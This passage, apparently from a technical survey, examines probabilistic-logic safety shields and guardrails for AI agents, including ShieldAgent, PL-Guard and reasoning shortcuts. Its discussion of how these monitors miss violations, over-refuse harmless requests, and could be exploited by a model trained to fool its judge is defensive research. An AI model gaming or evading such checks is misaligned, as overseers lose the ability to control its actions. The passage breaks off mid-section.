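Sharing also spreads harmful cooperation. At μ = 0.5, the group gets back only half a coin on average for each coin contributed. More shields still led to more contributions, and average reward fell. The groups with fully shared networks contributed the most, so the unshielded agents apparently learned to contribute too.

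Shielded agents may end up worse off by cooperating, even when cooperation benefits the group. Suppose the multiplier f is 2, each of the five players has one coin, and only two contribute. The pot doubles to 4 coins, and each player receives 0.8. The two contributors end up with 0.8 coins each, less than the one coin they would have had if nobody had contributed, and the other three have 1.8 each.

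Peysakhovich and Lerer instead add the partner's reward to the agent's own. If an agent in Stag Hunt gives both payoffs equal weight, hunting stag becomes the better choice once the partner's probability of hunting stag exceeds 0.2, down from 0.6, so it is better even with a partner that acts at random. In their experiments with the simple game, changing one of the two agents worked almost as well as changing both. In the spatial version, changing one agent helped little, because early in training the agents rarely stepped onto the stag together. Nobody has to specify the right action, but the agent has to know its partner's reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner can exploit such an agent in games where acting selfishly earns a higher reward.

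### Who chooses the outcome

Chatterji and Acar describe their shields as a way to select an equilibrium. This is accurate for Stag Hunt, where agents that have reached the stag have no reason to leave it. In Centipede, and in the public goods game when f is between 1 and 5, cooperation isn't an equilibrium because each player can gain by defecting, so the shield has to stay in place to override the agents' incentives. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) describes an idea from sociology that treats social norms as correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal such as a traffic light coordinates people's actions and nobody gains by ignoring it. A contribution forced by the shield isn't a norm in this sense.

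A programmer's choice can also look like a technical detail, such as the threshold at which a shield favours contributing. In a two-player version of the public goods game, the shield is supposed to steer agents towards the equilibrium for the average multiplier f. It favours contributing whenever the estimated average is at least 1, but contributing earns the contributor more than keeping the coins only when f is above 2. Between 1 and 2, the shield therefore favours contributing for the group's benefit, although the equilibrium is to keep the coins. When the average was 0.5, the shield favoured keeping the coins, and shielded agents earned slightly less than unshielded ones, which still contributed in the occasional rounds with a high f.

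Chatterji and Acar acknowledge that experts must define their method's constraints in advance, which is easy in simple games but hard in changing, real-world systems. They call for a balance between formal verification and shields that update themselves. This balance addresses the difficulty of writing good rules, but people can also disagree about which outcome the rules should produce.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two players each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. Bach gives the higher total, while Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. Two companies could each write a one-line shield for the outcome they consider fair.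 If one company chose Bach and the other Stravinsky, both agents would comply with their shields and earn nothing.

In experiments with learning agents, Stastny and colleagues found that cooperation broke down badly when the agents had trained on different fairness principles. It improved when at least one agent could switch between principles. However, an agent that can switch always ends up following the principle of one that can't, so each developer has a reason to build an agent that can't switch.

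## Written policies for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by clicking on web pages, running commands and sending messages. The rules for its behaviour are often already written in a company handbook or a law, but not as logical formulas. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses language models to turn such documents into formulas and to check each action an agent proposes against those formulas.

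### From a handbook to formulas

First, OpenAI's GPT-4o copies each policy from the document, along with its definitions, scope and source. One policy, from the handbook of the software company GitLab, forbids users to "access, modify, delete, or disseminate" confidential information without authorization.

GPT-4o then translates each policy into formulas over named predicates. For deletion, the published formula is:

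```
(is_confidential_data AND NOT is_authorized_user)
    IMPLIES NOT delete_data
```

This is an action rule because it restricts an action. Physical rules relate facts about the situation to each other, such as the rule that private data belongs to GitLab's "red" class. The formulas can use the temporal operators that ProbLog lacks, though the published GitLab examples don't.

GPT-4o revises the rules in repeated passes. It replaces vague predicates with ones that a tool can check, splits compound rules, and merges duplicates. Human experts can correct the result. The software then groups the rules by action. For example, when an agent tries to delete something, ShieldAgent checks only the rules that mention deletion and those closely related to them.

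### From a formula to a verdict

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a customer's file. ShieldAgent's tools, which include language models, search the page and the agent's history and set each fact to true or false. Here they conclude that the file is confidential and the user is not authorized. Two possible worlds remain, one in which the agent deletes the file and one in which it doesn't. Each world w gets the probability

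$$P(w)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{r\,:\,w\,\models\, r}\theta_r\Big)$$

The sum runs over the rules that hold in w, θᵣ is the weight of rule r, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

If the deletion rule is the only one and has a weight of 2, the world with the deletion scores e⁰ = 1 and the world without it scores e² = 7.39. Their probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88. ShieldAgent allows an action if

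$$P(\text{action})-P(\text{no action})\ \ge\ \varepsilon$$

The difference here is −0.76, so with ε = −0.5 ShieldAgent blocks the deletion. With a weight of 1, the difference would be −0.46, and ShieldAgent would allow the deletion even though it breaks the rule.

If the user is authorized, both worlds satisfy the rule and the difference is zero. The difference can't exceed zero when the policy contains only prohibitions with positive weights, because not acting always complies. Chen and colleagues suggest raising ε where safety matters more, but under such a policy any ε above zero would block every action. If ε is exactly zero, breaking a single rule blocks the action regardless of the rule's weight, as in a hard shield.

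The weights come from training on actions labelled safe or unsafe. A rule that often flags safe actions loses weight. But the published loss is zero for every unsafe action with a negative difference, however small, so training never strengthens a good prohibition that starts with a positive weight. The influence of such a rule therefore depends partly on its random starting weight.

### A weight is not a probability

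ShieldAgent's formula comes from Markov logic, which uses weighted rules to score whole worlds. In ProbLog, the 0.9 in front of a rule is the probability of a hidden fact, and it stays 0.9 whatever else is in the program. A Markov logic weight doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. Before anyone checks the file, the three predicates in the deletion rule allow eight worlds, and the rule fails in only one of them. With a weight of 2, the rule holds with probability 0.98. Once the file turns out to be confidential and the user unauthorized, the same weight gives 0.88, so an engineer who knows how often a rule holds can't just use that number as its weight.

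The two approaches also handle missing information differently. ProbLog treats anything it can't derive as false. In Markov logic, a statement that no rule mentions has a probability of 0.5, as does the authorized deletion above.

*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024), ShieldAgent's forerunner, applied Markov logic to messages instead of actions. Classifiers estimate how likely a message is to fall into categories such as self-harm, and how likely it is to be unsafe overall. Rules, which people had to write by hand, connect the categories, for example "self-harm implies unsafe". The score of a world is the product of the classifiers' probabilities, as in ProbLog, multiplied by the exponential of the summed weights of the rules that hold. In one example, this raises the probability that a message is unsafe from 0.48 to 0.63. Over six test collections, R²-Guard averaged 0.869 on a measure of how well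 it separated safe from unsafe messages, compared with 0.816 for taking the highest score from the same classifiers.

ShieldAgent automates rule writing but does not keep the classifiers' probabilities. Its tools have to decide whether the user is authorized even when the evidence is unclear, which brings back the rounding problem of the hard shield. Giving every fact a fixed value also makes the physical rules useless for the verdict, because each rule is then equally true in both worlds and cancels out. In R²-Guard, the categories remain uncertain, so a physical rule can correct a classifier's uncertain output.

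### How well it detects violations

Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on 3,110 recorded runs of a web agent on six sites, including a shop, a forum and GitLab. The agent complied with all policies in half of the runs. In the other half, attacks on the agent or its environment had led it to violate at least one policy. The table averages the results for the two kinds of attack. GuardAgent is an earlier system in which one language-model agent checks another.

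| Method | Accuracy | False alarms | Violated rules found | GPT-4o queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.5 |
| One prompt per rule | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 29.3 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 10.4 | 32.5 |

ShieldAgent leads the best alternative by 8 percentage points. The 11.3 per cent in the paper's abstract matches ShieldAgent's relative gain over prompting rule by rule. The paper also uses that slow method as the baseline for its reported reductions of 64.7 per cent in queries and 58.2 per cent in time. ShieldAgent uses ten times as many queries as a single prompt and takes five times as long.

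Because half the runs were safe, the accuracy and false-alarm rate imply that ShieldAgent missed about 13 per cent of the unsafe runs. On three older benchmarks, its accuracy was between 87 and 94 per cent, 4 to 9 points above the best alternative. (The caption of a detailed table for one of them, AgentHarm, describes its numbers as "slightly perturbed" by 0.1 and gives no reason. The change is too small to affect the comparison.)

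In another test, ShieldAgent checked a web agent's actions as the agent worked and gave it feedback. Among the tasks the agent completed, the share that complied with policy rose from 67.9 to 80.5 per cent on a map site and from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent on GitLab. About half of the completed GitLab tasks still broke a rule. The figures leave out failed tasks, so they don't show how much useful work the checks prevented.

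### ProbLog behind a language model

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ProbLog to check a chatbot's answers rather than an agent's actions. After a language model drafts an answer, the software asks the model whether each predicate, such as "the response refuses", is true. It takes the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next word, rescales them to sum to 1, and uses them as probabilistic facts.

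One user asks how to blow up a balloon, and the draft apparently refuses. The model gives "the response refuses" a probability of 0.867 and "the context is benign" a probability of 0.621. Under the rules, refusing a benign request is over-refusal, with a probability of 0.867 × 0.621 = 0.54. Because this exceeds the threshold of 0.5, the software instructs the model to answer helpfully.

Chatterji and colleagues tested four methods on 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests, with another language model as the grader.

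| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard let through one harmful answer compared with the judge's twelve, but it refused 36 harmless requests compared with the judge's 13. A stricter judge might have made the same tradeoff. PL-Guard's clearer advantage is that a person can see which number caused a mistake. In one failure, the model gave a request for someone else's official record only a 0.060 probability of being harmful, so ProbLog's inference was correct but its input was wrong.

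The multiplication in the balloon example assumes that the two judgements are independent, although the same model made both from the same text. Suppose the model gives a request and its answer each a 0.7 probability of being harmful. The product is 0.49, just below the threshold. If the answer is harmful in exactly the cases where the request is, the probability that both are harmful is 0.7.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that handle files. In its example, file A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and a redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. An agent redacts A, merges it with B and sends the result to an outsider. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is 1 − (1 − 0.09)(1 − 0.2) = 0.272. In the worst case it is 0.3, which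 happens if the tool fails only when A is sensitive and B is sensitive only when the tool works. The gap can be much larger. If the agent redacts the same file twice, assuming independence lowers the calculated chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.01, but a tool that overlooks a name once will probably overlook it again.

A programmer who knows about such a dependence can write it into a ProbLog program. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead compute an upper limit on the risk that holds for every possible dependence. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of facts, so they use a faster approximation that can only overestimate the risk. This approximation may block some harmless actions, and it still relies on the individual probabilities being right.

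### Does the rule match the document?

Even the published GitLab example contains translation errors. The list of predicates includes `user_authorized`, while the formula uses `is_authorized_user`. The description reads "The user has authorized to perform actions on the data", so it is unclear whether the user gives permission or needs it. The extracted definition of confidential information describes unauthorized access to data, not the data itself.

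A more serious error is in the instructions that Chen and colleagues give GPT-4o. As a model translation of "only authorized users can access personal data", the prompt offers:

```
(is_authorized AND has_legitimate_need)
    IMPLIES access_personal_data
```

The implication is backwards. An unauthorized user who opens the data satisfies this formula, and an authorized user who has a legitimate need for the data but doesn't open it violates the formula. The correct formula is `access_personal_data IMPLIES is_authorized`. The translation also adds a condition about legitimate need, which is vague and isn't in the original sentence.

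The benchmark can't measure such errors well, because Chen and colleagues built its unsafe runs to violate policies they had already extracted. It probably doesn't test any provision they failed to extract.

Several systems from 2026 add checks to the translation. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler in which a language model proposes rules and ordinary software repairs or rejects the defective ones. The compiler reduced 79 candidate rules from an airline's policy to 10, and 53 from a retailer's policy to 5. Structural defects affected 37 per cent of the raw airline extractions and 13 per cent of the retail ones. The software examines each rule separately, so two accepted rules can still block each other.

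In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a formal specification of the policy, a program that checks compliance, and a computer-checked proof that the program matches the specification. A person still has to compare the specification with the original text. As with the flight rules that DeepSeek translated for drones, software can confirm that a formula is well formed even when it means the wrong thing.

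*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses language models to draft and criticise rules in Cedar, a language for permissions. The resulting rules cover substantially more of a medical benchmark's written policy than earlier hand-coded ones, though coverage doesn't ensure accuracy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gives its verifier, also a language model, both the original policy and the checklist extracted from it, so the verifier may detect omissions from the checklist.

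### Who decides what is true?

A correct formula still needs someone to decide whether the data is confidential and the user authorized. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models make such judgements in *SafePyramid*. They gave each model 1,000 conversations with written policies and asked which rules each conversation violated. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, named exactly the right rules in 54.0 per cent of cases when the rules were independent. This fell to 35.3 per cent when some rules had exceptions or extra conditions, and to 12.9 per cent when the policy also used invented concepts.

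The 54 per cent score could reflect high accuracy on individual rules. The simplest policies had 16 rules on average, so a model that judged each rule correctly 96 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get about the same score. But even a judge with that accuracy would have many chances to make a mistake when an agent takes many steps under many rules.

Much of the difficulty is in combining rules, which a logic program could do instead. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 about one rule at a time, with the relevant context already sorted, its score rose from 35.3 to 51.5 per cent on policies with exceptions but fell from 54.0 to 47.8 per cent on independent rules. A logic program can't correct those errors, because they come from misreading the conversation. GPT-5.5 sometimes matched a keyword and missed that the chatbot was denying a claim or reporting someone else's.

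PL-Guard keeps the probabilities, which helps only if they are accurate. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities are not calibrated, so statements rated at 0.9 may not be true nine times out of ten.

### Filtering and training

ShieldAgent's training changes only the weights of its rules. The agent it checks receives an explanation and can try something else, but learns nothing lasting. PL-Guard likewise has the model rewrite an answer without changing the model. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that adds a warning to the agent's prompt when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a limit, for example when the estimate is 0.86 and the limit is 0.9. Such filters work even with models whose weights the operator can't change, but the old behaviour returns when the operator removes the filter.

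*MENTOR* (2026) comes closer to a probabilistic logic shield. While an agent writes a command to a tool, the software changes the probabilities of the next word fragments based on which tools and arguments are unsafe and which would advance the task. This reweights the agent's choices before it acts, but doesn't train the agent either.

A verdict can also serve as a reward for training the model by reinforcement learning. In *Self-ReSET* (2026), a safety verifier gives a response 1 point if it is safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. This reward applies only to the response the model gave, while the safety loss of Yang and colleagues corrects every available action at once.

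The car's safety loss covered five actions, but a language model can write a practically unlimited number of commands, so a trainer would have to estimate the loss from samples. ShieldAgent's true-or-false facts would give the network no gradient. PL-Guard's facts are network outputs that ProbLog can differentiate, so training through its rules is possible in principle. Chatterji and colleagues used the rules only to repair answers. Such training could teach the model to exploit the judge's mistakes, for instance by writing harmful answers that the judge rates as harmless.

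## When a network gives the symbols another meaning

Suppose a car must stop whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian. A developer writes this rule as a program and trains a network through it, using camera images labelled only with the correct decision, stop or go. The network can get every decision right while classifying each pedestrian as a red light, because the car must stop for both.

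*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) continues the example with an ambulance that uses the same network. Its program lets it drive through red lights in an emergency. Although the rules and all the training labels were correct, the network outputs "red light" when a pedestrian steps onto the road, and the ambulance drives on.

A network has learned a reasoning shortcut when it fits the training labels as well as any network could, but its symbols don't match the things they are named after. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the shortcut already has the lowest possible loss. Tests that check only the decisions can't detect the shortcut.

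Every guarantee of a shield depends on such symbols. We can prove that a car never accelerates when `pedestrian` is true, but the proof does not protect pedestrians if the network classifies them as something else.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues treat a trained network as a map α from the true situation to the one it reports. A map fits the training data if the program makes the same decision in the reported situation as in the true one:

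$$N=\sum_{\alpha}\mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every situation } g \text{ in the data}\}$$

Here β(g) is the decision the rules give in situation g, and the sum counts the maps that pass. One of them is the correct map, and the other N − 1 are shortcuts.

The driving example is small enough to count by hand.

| True situation | Ordinary drive | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | go | go |
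| Red light only | stop | go |
| Pedestrian only | stop | stop |
| Both | stop | stop |

If the data contain only ordinary drives, the network must report a clear road correctly, but it can report each of the other three situations as any of those three. That gives 3³ = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts.

Adding emergencies to the training data leaves only four maps, because the network must now also recognise a red light without a pedestrian. It can still confuse "pedestrian only" with "both", but it always detects the pedestrian, so the confusion affects neither decision.

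The network's design also matters. If one detector processes only the traffic light and another only the road, neither can respond to the other's input, so the correct map is the only one that fits, even without emergencies. With real images, however, this design requires first locating the traffic light.

For a collection of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no facts, the published count of maps is about 10⁹⁰³, which is too many to list. The survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called countrss that estimates the count before training. It rewrites the problem as a logical formula and approximates the number of solutions.

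*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead examines whether a set of rules allows any shortcuts. It traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as two symbols that can trade places without changing any result. Other shortcuts can remain even when no such swap exists, so checking for swaps is not enough to rule shortcuts out.

### What networks learn in practice

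Even when many shortcuts are possible, training might still find the correct map. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023, first on the digit-addition task, with training data that covered all 100 pairs of digits. When a single network processed both images together, 29 of 30 DeepProbLog models with nearly perfect sums had learned a shortcut. Such a network can, for example, classify a 3 and a 5 as two 4s.

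When the network read each image separately, as in the original DeepProbLog experiment, none of the 30 models had a shortcut. A pair of identical digits then determines how that digit must be read. If the two add up to 8, for example, each must be a 4.

This protection depends on the training data. In a second test, the networks read each image separately but saw only 16 of the 100 pairs, with either two even digits or two odd ones. A network that reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7 gets all the even sums right. (By the published equations, six readings fit the even digits and six fit the odd ones, for a total of 36. The paper gives 49.)

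The results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, on a scale from 0 to 100. DeepProbLog scored 85.1 on the sums and 0.1 on the digits. Labelling just the 4s and 9s should in theory determine the reading of every other digit, but adding these labels left the digit score at 0.1. The score rose to 88.0 only when the loss also favoured using all ten digits about equally often, and to 96.2 when the network also had to reconstruct the images. Training may therefore fail to find the correct map even when it is the only one that fits.

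The third test used BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with about 16,000 training images. The network had to predict 21 facts, such as whether there was a green light or an obstacle, and the program used them to derive which of four actions were possible.

| DeepProbLog training | Score on actions | Score on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels, with predictions spread out | 72.1 | 48.1 |
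| Action labels and fact labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Fact labels only, then detector frozen | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The networks that were better at recognising facts were worse at choosing actions. A developer who compared them only on their actions would pick one of the first two. Poor labels may explain part of the loss in the last two rows, since many images in which a left turn was possible lacked labels for the facts that would justify it.

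### Labels and additional tasks

Labelling the facts directly is the most obvious remedy, and the table shows that it helps, but it is expensive. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, ruling out every shortcut can require labels for all combinations of facts, because a flexible network may fit the labelled combinations and get the others wrong. Large pretrained models could supply labels cheaply, but they sometimes misidentify even basic concepts. A 2025 method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia needs only a few labelled examples (prototypes) of each concept and classifies new images by their similarity to them. The method works only if images of the same concept form clear clusters inside the network.

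A second task can replace some of these labels, as the emergencies did in the driving example. In 2023 Marconato and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A network that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 still gets every sum right. The products rule out this reading but allow any reading of the 2, because it appears only in a product with 0. DeepProbLog scored 0.0 on the digits when it learned from sums alone, 37.6 from products alone, and 99.8 from both.

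A poorly chosen second task can leave some shortcuts in place, as when a network learns both the sum of two digits and which digit is larger. Developers can also add rules, such as that a traffic light is never red and green at once. This rule keeps the network from confusing red lights with pedestrians, provided that pedestrians and green lights appear together in the data. Developers can't add such rules to arithmetic without changing what addition means.

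The survey compares ten remedies. Labels and prototypes prevented all shortcuts on the arithmetic tasks and on two kinds of artificial scenes. Researchers had evaluated four of the ten remedies, including labels and prototypes, on the real driving scenes, and none of those four prevented all shortcuts there.

### A detector that learns to deny hazards

Solutions become more trivial as the labels contain less information. Marra and colleagues describe a variant of digit addition with three images, where the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network can satisfy this requirement by reading every image as 0.

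The safety loss uses no labels at all, and its gradient can reach the detector. In the car example of Yang and colleagues, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.9h, where h is the reported probability of an obstacle in front. For a car that always accelerates, the safety loss and its slope are

$$L(h)=-\ln(1-0.9h)\qquad\qquad \frac{dL}{dh}=\frac{0.9}{1-0.9h}$$

At h = 0.8 the loss is 1.27 and the slope is 0.9/0.28 = 3.21. The slope is positive for every h, so training the detector on this loss alone lowers h whatever the camera shows. The loss reaches zero when the detector reports a clear road in every image. (This result and the others in this subsection are derivations from the published formulas, not experimental findings.)

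Training on records of past drives doesn't have this flaw, because the query is what happened on the drive. The safety loss always uses `safe` as the query, even when the car has just crashed.

In the full method, the loss uses the safety of the shielded policy. If the base policy accelerates half the time and the other actions are perfectly safe, that safety is (1 + x²)/(1 + x), where x = 1 − 0.9h.

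| Reported probability of an obstacle | 0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the shielded policy | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The calculated safety is lowest at about h = 0.65. Whether or not there is an obstacle, training pushes readings above this point towards 1, because a higher reading makes the shield suppress acceleration more strongly, and pushes readings below it towards 0, where the loss is zero. If the base policy accelerates 90 per cent of the time, the turning point moves to about 0.84, and the detector then learns to lower a reading of 0.8. A car whose base policy accelerates more often is therefore more likely to end up with a detector that misses obstacles.

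Rewards can have the same effect. The shielded probability of accelerating rises when the detector reports a lower h, so if the car accelerates and earns a reward, the policy gradient also lowers h. In the example with equal odds, a reward of 1 pushes h down with a slope of 2.51 at h = 0.8. A negative reward for a crash raises h, so this part of the training does contain evidence about obstacles, but it mixes whether there was an obstacle with whether accelerating was rewarded.

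The 2023 experiments could not reveal any of this, because they used pretrained, frozen detectors. Freezing the detector is also the simplest remedy. The software treats h as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the policy learns to avoid the obstacle and the detector doesn't change. But a frozen detector can't learn from the agent's experience.

Separate supervision lets it keep learning, but labels are not enough if the safety gradient still reaches the detector. Suppose an image certainly shows an obstacle, and training combines the usual loss for a correct label, −ln h, with the safety loss at weight α. For the car that always accelerates, the total is lowest at

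$$h=\frac{1}{0.9\,(1+\alpha)}$$

or at h = 1 if this formula gives more than 1. With α = 1, the detector learns to report 0.56 for an obstacle that is certainly there. Only a weight below about 0.11 leaves the correct answer unchanged. It is therefore safer to train the detector on labels and block the safety gradient than to rely on the labels to outweigh it.

### Symbols learned from broken rules

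An agent can also learn its symbols from feedback about its moves, as in Han and colleagues' puzzle tasks. Each training example pairs a move with a label, which is 1 if the puzzle obeyed the rules before and after the move and 0 otherwise. The network outputs a probability distribution over possible boards. To predict whether a move is allowed, the software adds the probabilities of all boards on which the move's conditions hold. Training then compares this prediction with the label.

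A network can't lower this loss by never predicting a conflict, because it would be wrong about every move that broke a rule. The feedback can also determine what the symbols mean. In Sudoku, each action names a digit, such as "write a 1 in this cell". A network that confused 1s with 2s would predict that a 1 may go next to another 1, and the next time the agent made such a move, the feedback would show that the prediction was wrong.

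Hazards that rule out the same actions don't have this protection. The safety program for the simulated city treats pedestrians and military zones alike, since the agent may not enter a cell that contains either. That did no harm because the sensors were perfect. But a network that learned both symbols from rule violations could swap them, and if somebody later allowed the agent to enter military zones, the shield would let it enter cells that contain pedestrians.

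The survey by Marconato and colleagues describes a similar case in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent has to reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door, and avoid lava throughout. Nothing in this task distinguishes the pickaxe from the gem, so the network may swap them. The swap doesn't affect the agent's performance on this task, but it can cause problems when the agent reuses the symbols for another task, such as one that requires only the gem.

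Unlike learning from labels, learning this way requires the agent or somebody else to make some of the moves that break a rule to find out which ones do. This is harmless in a puzzle, but on a road it brings back the danger that shields are meant to prevent.

### Being unsure which symbol is true

If a network can't learn from its training data whether an image shows a red light or a pedestrian, its output should ideally reflect that either is possible. Many models can't represent this uncertainty because they treat the symbols as independent given the image.

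One example is a traffic light that must show exactly one of red and green. If the network gives red a probability p and green a probability q, both are on with probability pq, and neither is on with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The rule holds with certainty only if both products are zero, so one of the two probabilities must be 1 and the other 0. A network that expresses uncertainty by giving each colour a probability of 0.5 satisfies the rule with probability 0.5 and has a semantic loss of 0.69. The loss is zero only if the network is certain of one colour, whether or not the image justifies that certainty.

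The car's stopping rule has the same effect. If the network gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each, a clear road still has a probability of 0.25. Stopping has a probability of 1 only if the network gives at least one of the two a probability of 1.

According to the survey, van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for most kinds of rules, models that assume independence can't represent their own uncertainty about shortcuts. This helps explain why such networks are usually confident about symbols they have learned wrongly.

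Marra and colleagues reply that independence is a modelling choice and not a general feature of the field. In DeepProbLog, for instance, rules can make facts depend on each other, as in the burglar alarm example. They accept that the 2025 results apply to models that do assume independence. For the traffic light, an annotated disjunction is enough:

```
0.5::light(red); 0.5::light(green).
```

The network can now be unsure of the colour and still satisfy the rule. The same works for the driving scene if a single network chooses among all four situations:

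```
0.0::scene(clear); 0.5::scene(red_light);
0.5::scene(pedestrian); 0.0::scene(both).
```

The car is now certain to stop, although the network's output doesn't identify the reason. But the 21 facts of the real driving scenes would need more than two million alternatives, and developers often assume independence because it keeps the calculation small. A practical program would use disjunctions only for small groups of facts that are easy to confuse.

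A model that can express uncertainty doesn't necessarily learn to do so. In the example, the loss is zero if the network is certain of a red light, certain of a pedestrian, or split evenly between them. Something else has to favour the split. The survey describes two methods for this:

- bears (2024) trains several networks, usually 5 to 10, that all make the right decisions but are encouraged to disagree about the symbols. It then averages their answers. Where the data determine the meaning of a symbol, the networks agree and the average stays confident. Where one network reports a red light and another a pedestrian, the average is uncertain.
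- NeSyDM (2026) trains a single network that fills in the facts step by step, so later facts can depend on earlier ones. Its probabilities were at least as accurate as those of bears, and so were its readings in unfamiliar conditions.

Neither method finds the correct meaning, but a shield can use the uncertainty. In an emergency with a pedestrian on the road, the ambulance with the original shortcut rates driving on as perfectly safe. If it instead splits the probability evenly between a red light and a pedestrian, it gives driving on a 0.5 probability of being safe. It would be just as cautious at an empty crossing with a red light, because the network can't distinguish the two scenes.

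Han and colleagues' network can also represent such a split, since it assigns probabilities to whole boards. But their method discards this uncertainty when it uses only the most probable board to decide which moves to block.

Developers can also use uncertainty to reduce the amount of labelling needed, by asking people to label only the facts about which the networks disagree. In the driving example, these are red lights and pedestrians but not green lights. According to the survey, using bears to choose what to label worked better than relying on the uncertainty of a standard model, which is often confident about the symbols it has confused.

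## Duties that apply once another duty is broken

Even if a network gives every symbol its intended meaning, a shield can enforce only the rules that its program can express. Logic programs express definitions and exceptions well, and these make up much of the law. They have more trouble with what philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only after someone has broken another duty. For example, a driver must not hit anything, but a driver who is going to hit something must still brake.

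### The British Nationality Act as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translates about 50 of the 1981 Act's 73 pages into about 500 Prolog-style rules. One student did the translation in two months without legal help.

Under the Act's first clause, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time, a parent was a citizen or had settled in the country. Slightly simplified, the rule is:

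```
citizen(X) :- born_in_uk(X), born_after_start(X),
              parent(Z, X), qualified_at_birth_of(Z, X).
```

The rule closely follows the wording of the clause, so a lawyer can compare the two. When the program lacks a fact, such as a place of birth, it prompts the user for that fact and can show which rule requires it.

The translation still took trial and error. Under a later section, the marriage of a child's parents can make the child legitimate, so a man can become the legal father on a particular date. The predicate `parent` therefore needed a date, and so did every rule that used it.

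Laws often give a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. Section 11 made certain people citizens on the day the Act came into force, but a separate subsection excluded some of them. Sergot and colleagues handled this with negation as failure:

```
citizen_at_start(X) :- citizen_of_uk_and_colonies(X),
                       right_of_abode(X), not(excluded(X)).
```

The program excludes a person only if it can prove that an exception applies. If Parliament adds an exception, a programmer adds a rule for `excluded` without changing this one. The same pattern lets an ambulance through a red light in an emergency.

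### When missing information counts as proof

Negation as failure gives correct results only if the program covers every case in which a statement holds. For example, another clause of the Act counts an abandoned newborn as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program can't derive that either of them qualifies. It then concludes by negation as failure that neither does, treats this as proof of the contrary, and denies the infant the citizenship that the clause was meant to grant. Sergot and colleagues fixed this by requiring positive evidence that the parents don't qualify.

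A broken camera causes the same problem in a car. If it supplies no fact about an obstacle, `not(obstacle(front))` succeeds and the program treats the road as clear. A programmer can reverse the default, so that the road counts as blocked until a sensor detects that it is clear. But this works only for hazards that somebody has thought of, which may not include black ice.

Kowalski, in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, points out that negation as failure treats every definition as complete, whether or not the programmer intended it. He suggests using it only for predicates explicitly declared complete. A programmer could declare a list of the months of the year complete, but could hardly do the same for a list of things that can go wrong on a road.

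The Act also prohibits the Secretary of State from taking away a person's citizenship unless the Secretary is satisfied that keeping it would not be in the public interest. Kowalski treats prohibitions as integrity constraints, which are combinations of facts that must not occur together. If this one were written as an ordinary rule, that the Secretary is satisfied if the Secretary has taken away someone's citizenship, the program would infer from any record of such a decision that the Secretary had been satisfied, and it would never detect a violation. The rules for `unsafe` in the programs for cars and games work in a similar way to these constraints.

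### How the duty to brake disappears

Suppose a car must not collide, and if it does collide, it must be braking. The obvious program has one rule for each duty:

```
unsafe :- crash.
unsafe :- crash, not(act(brake)).
safe :- not(unsafe).
```

The rule about braking has no effect, because it applies only when there is a crash, and any crash already makes `unsafe` true.

| Collision | Braking | Duty not to collide | Duty to brake in a collision | `safe` |
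|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | kept | kept | true |
| no | no | kept | kept | true |
| yes | yes | broken | kept | false |
| yes | no | broken | broken | false |

With C for a collision and B for braking, the proof is one line:

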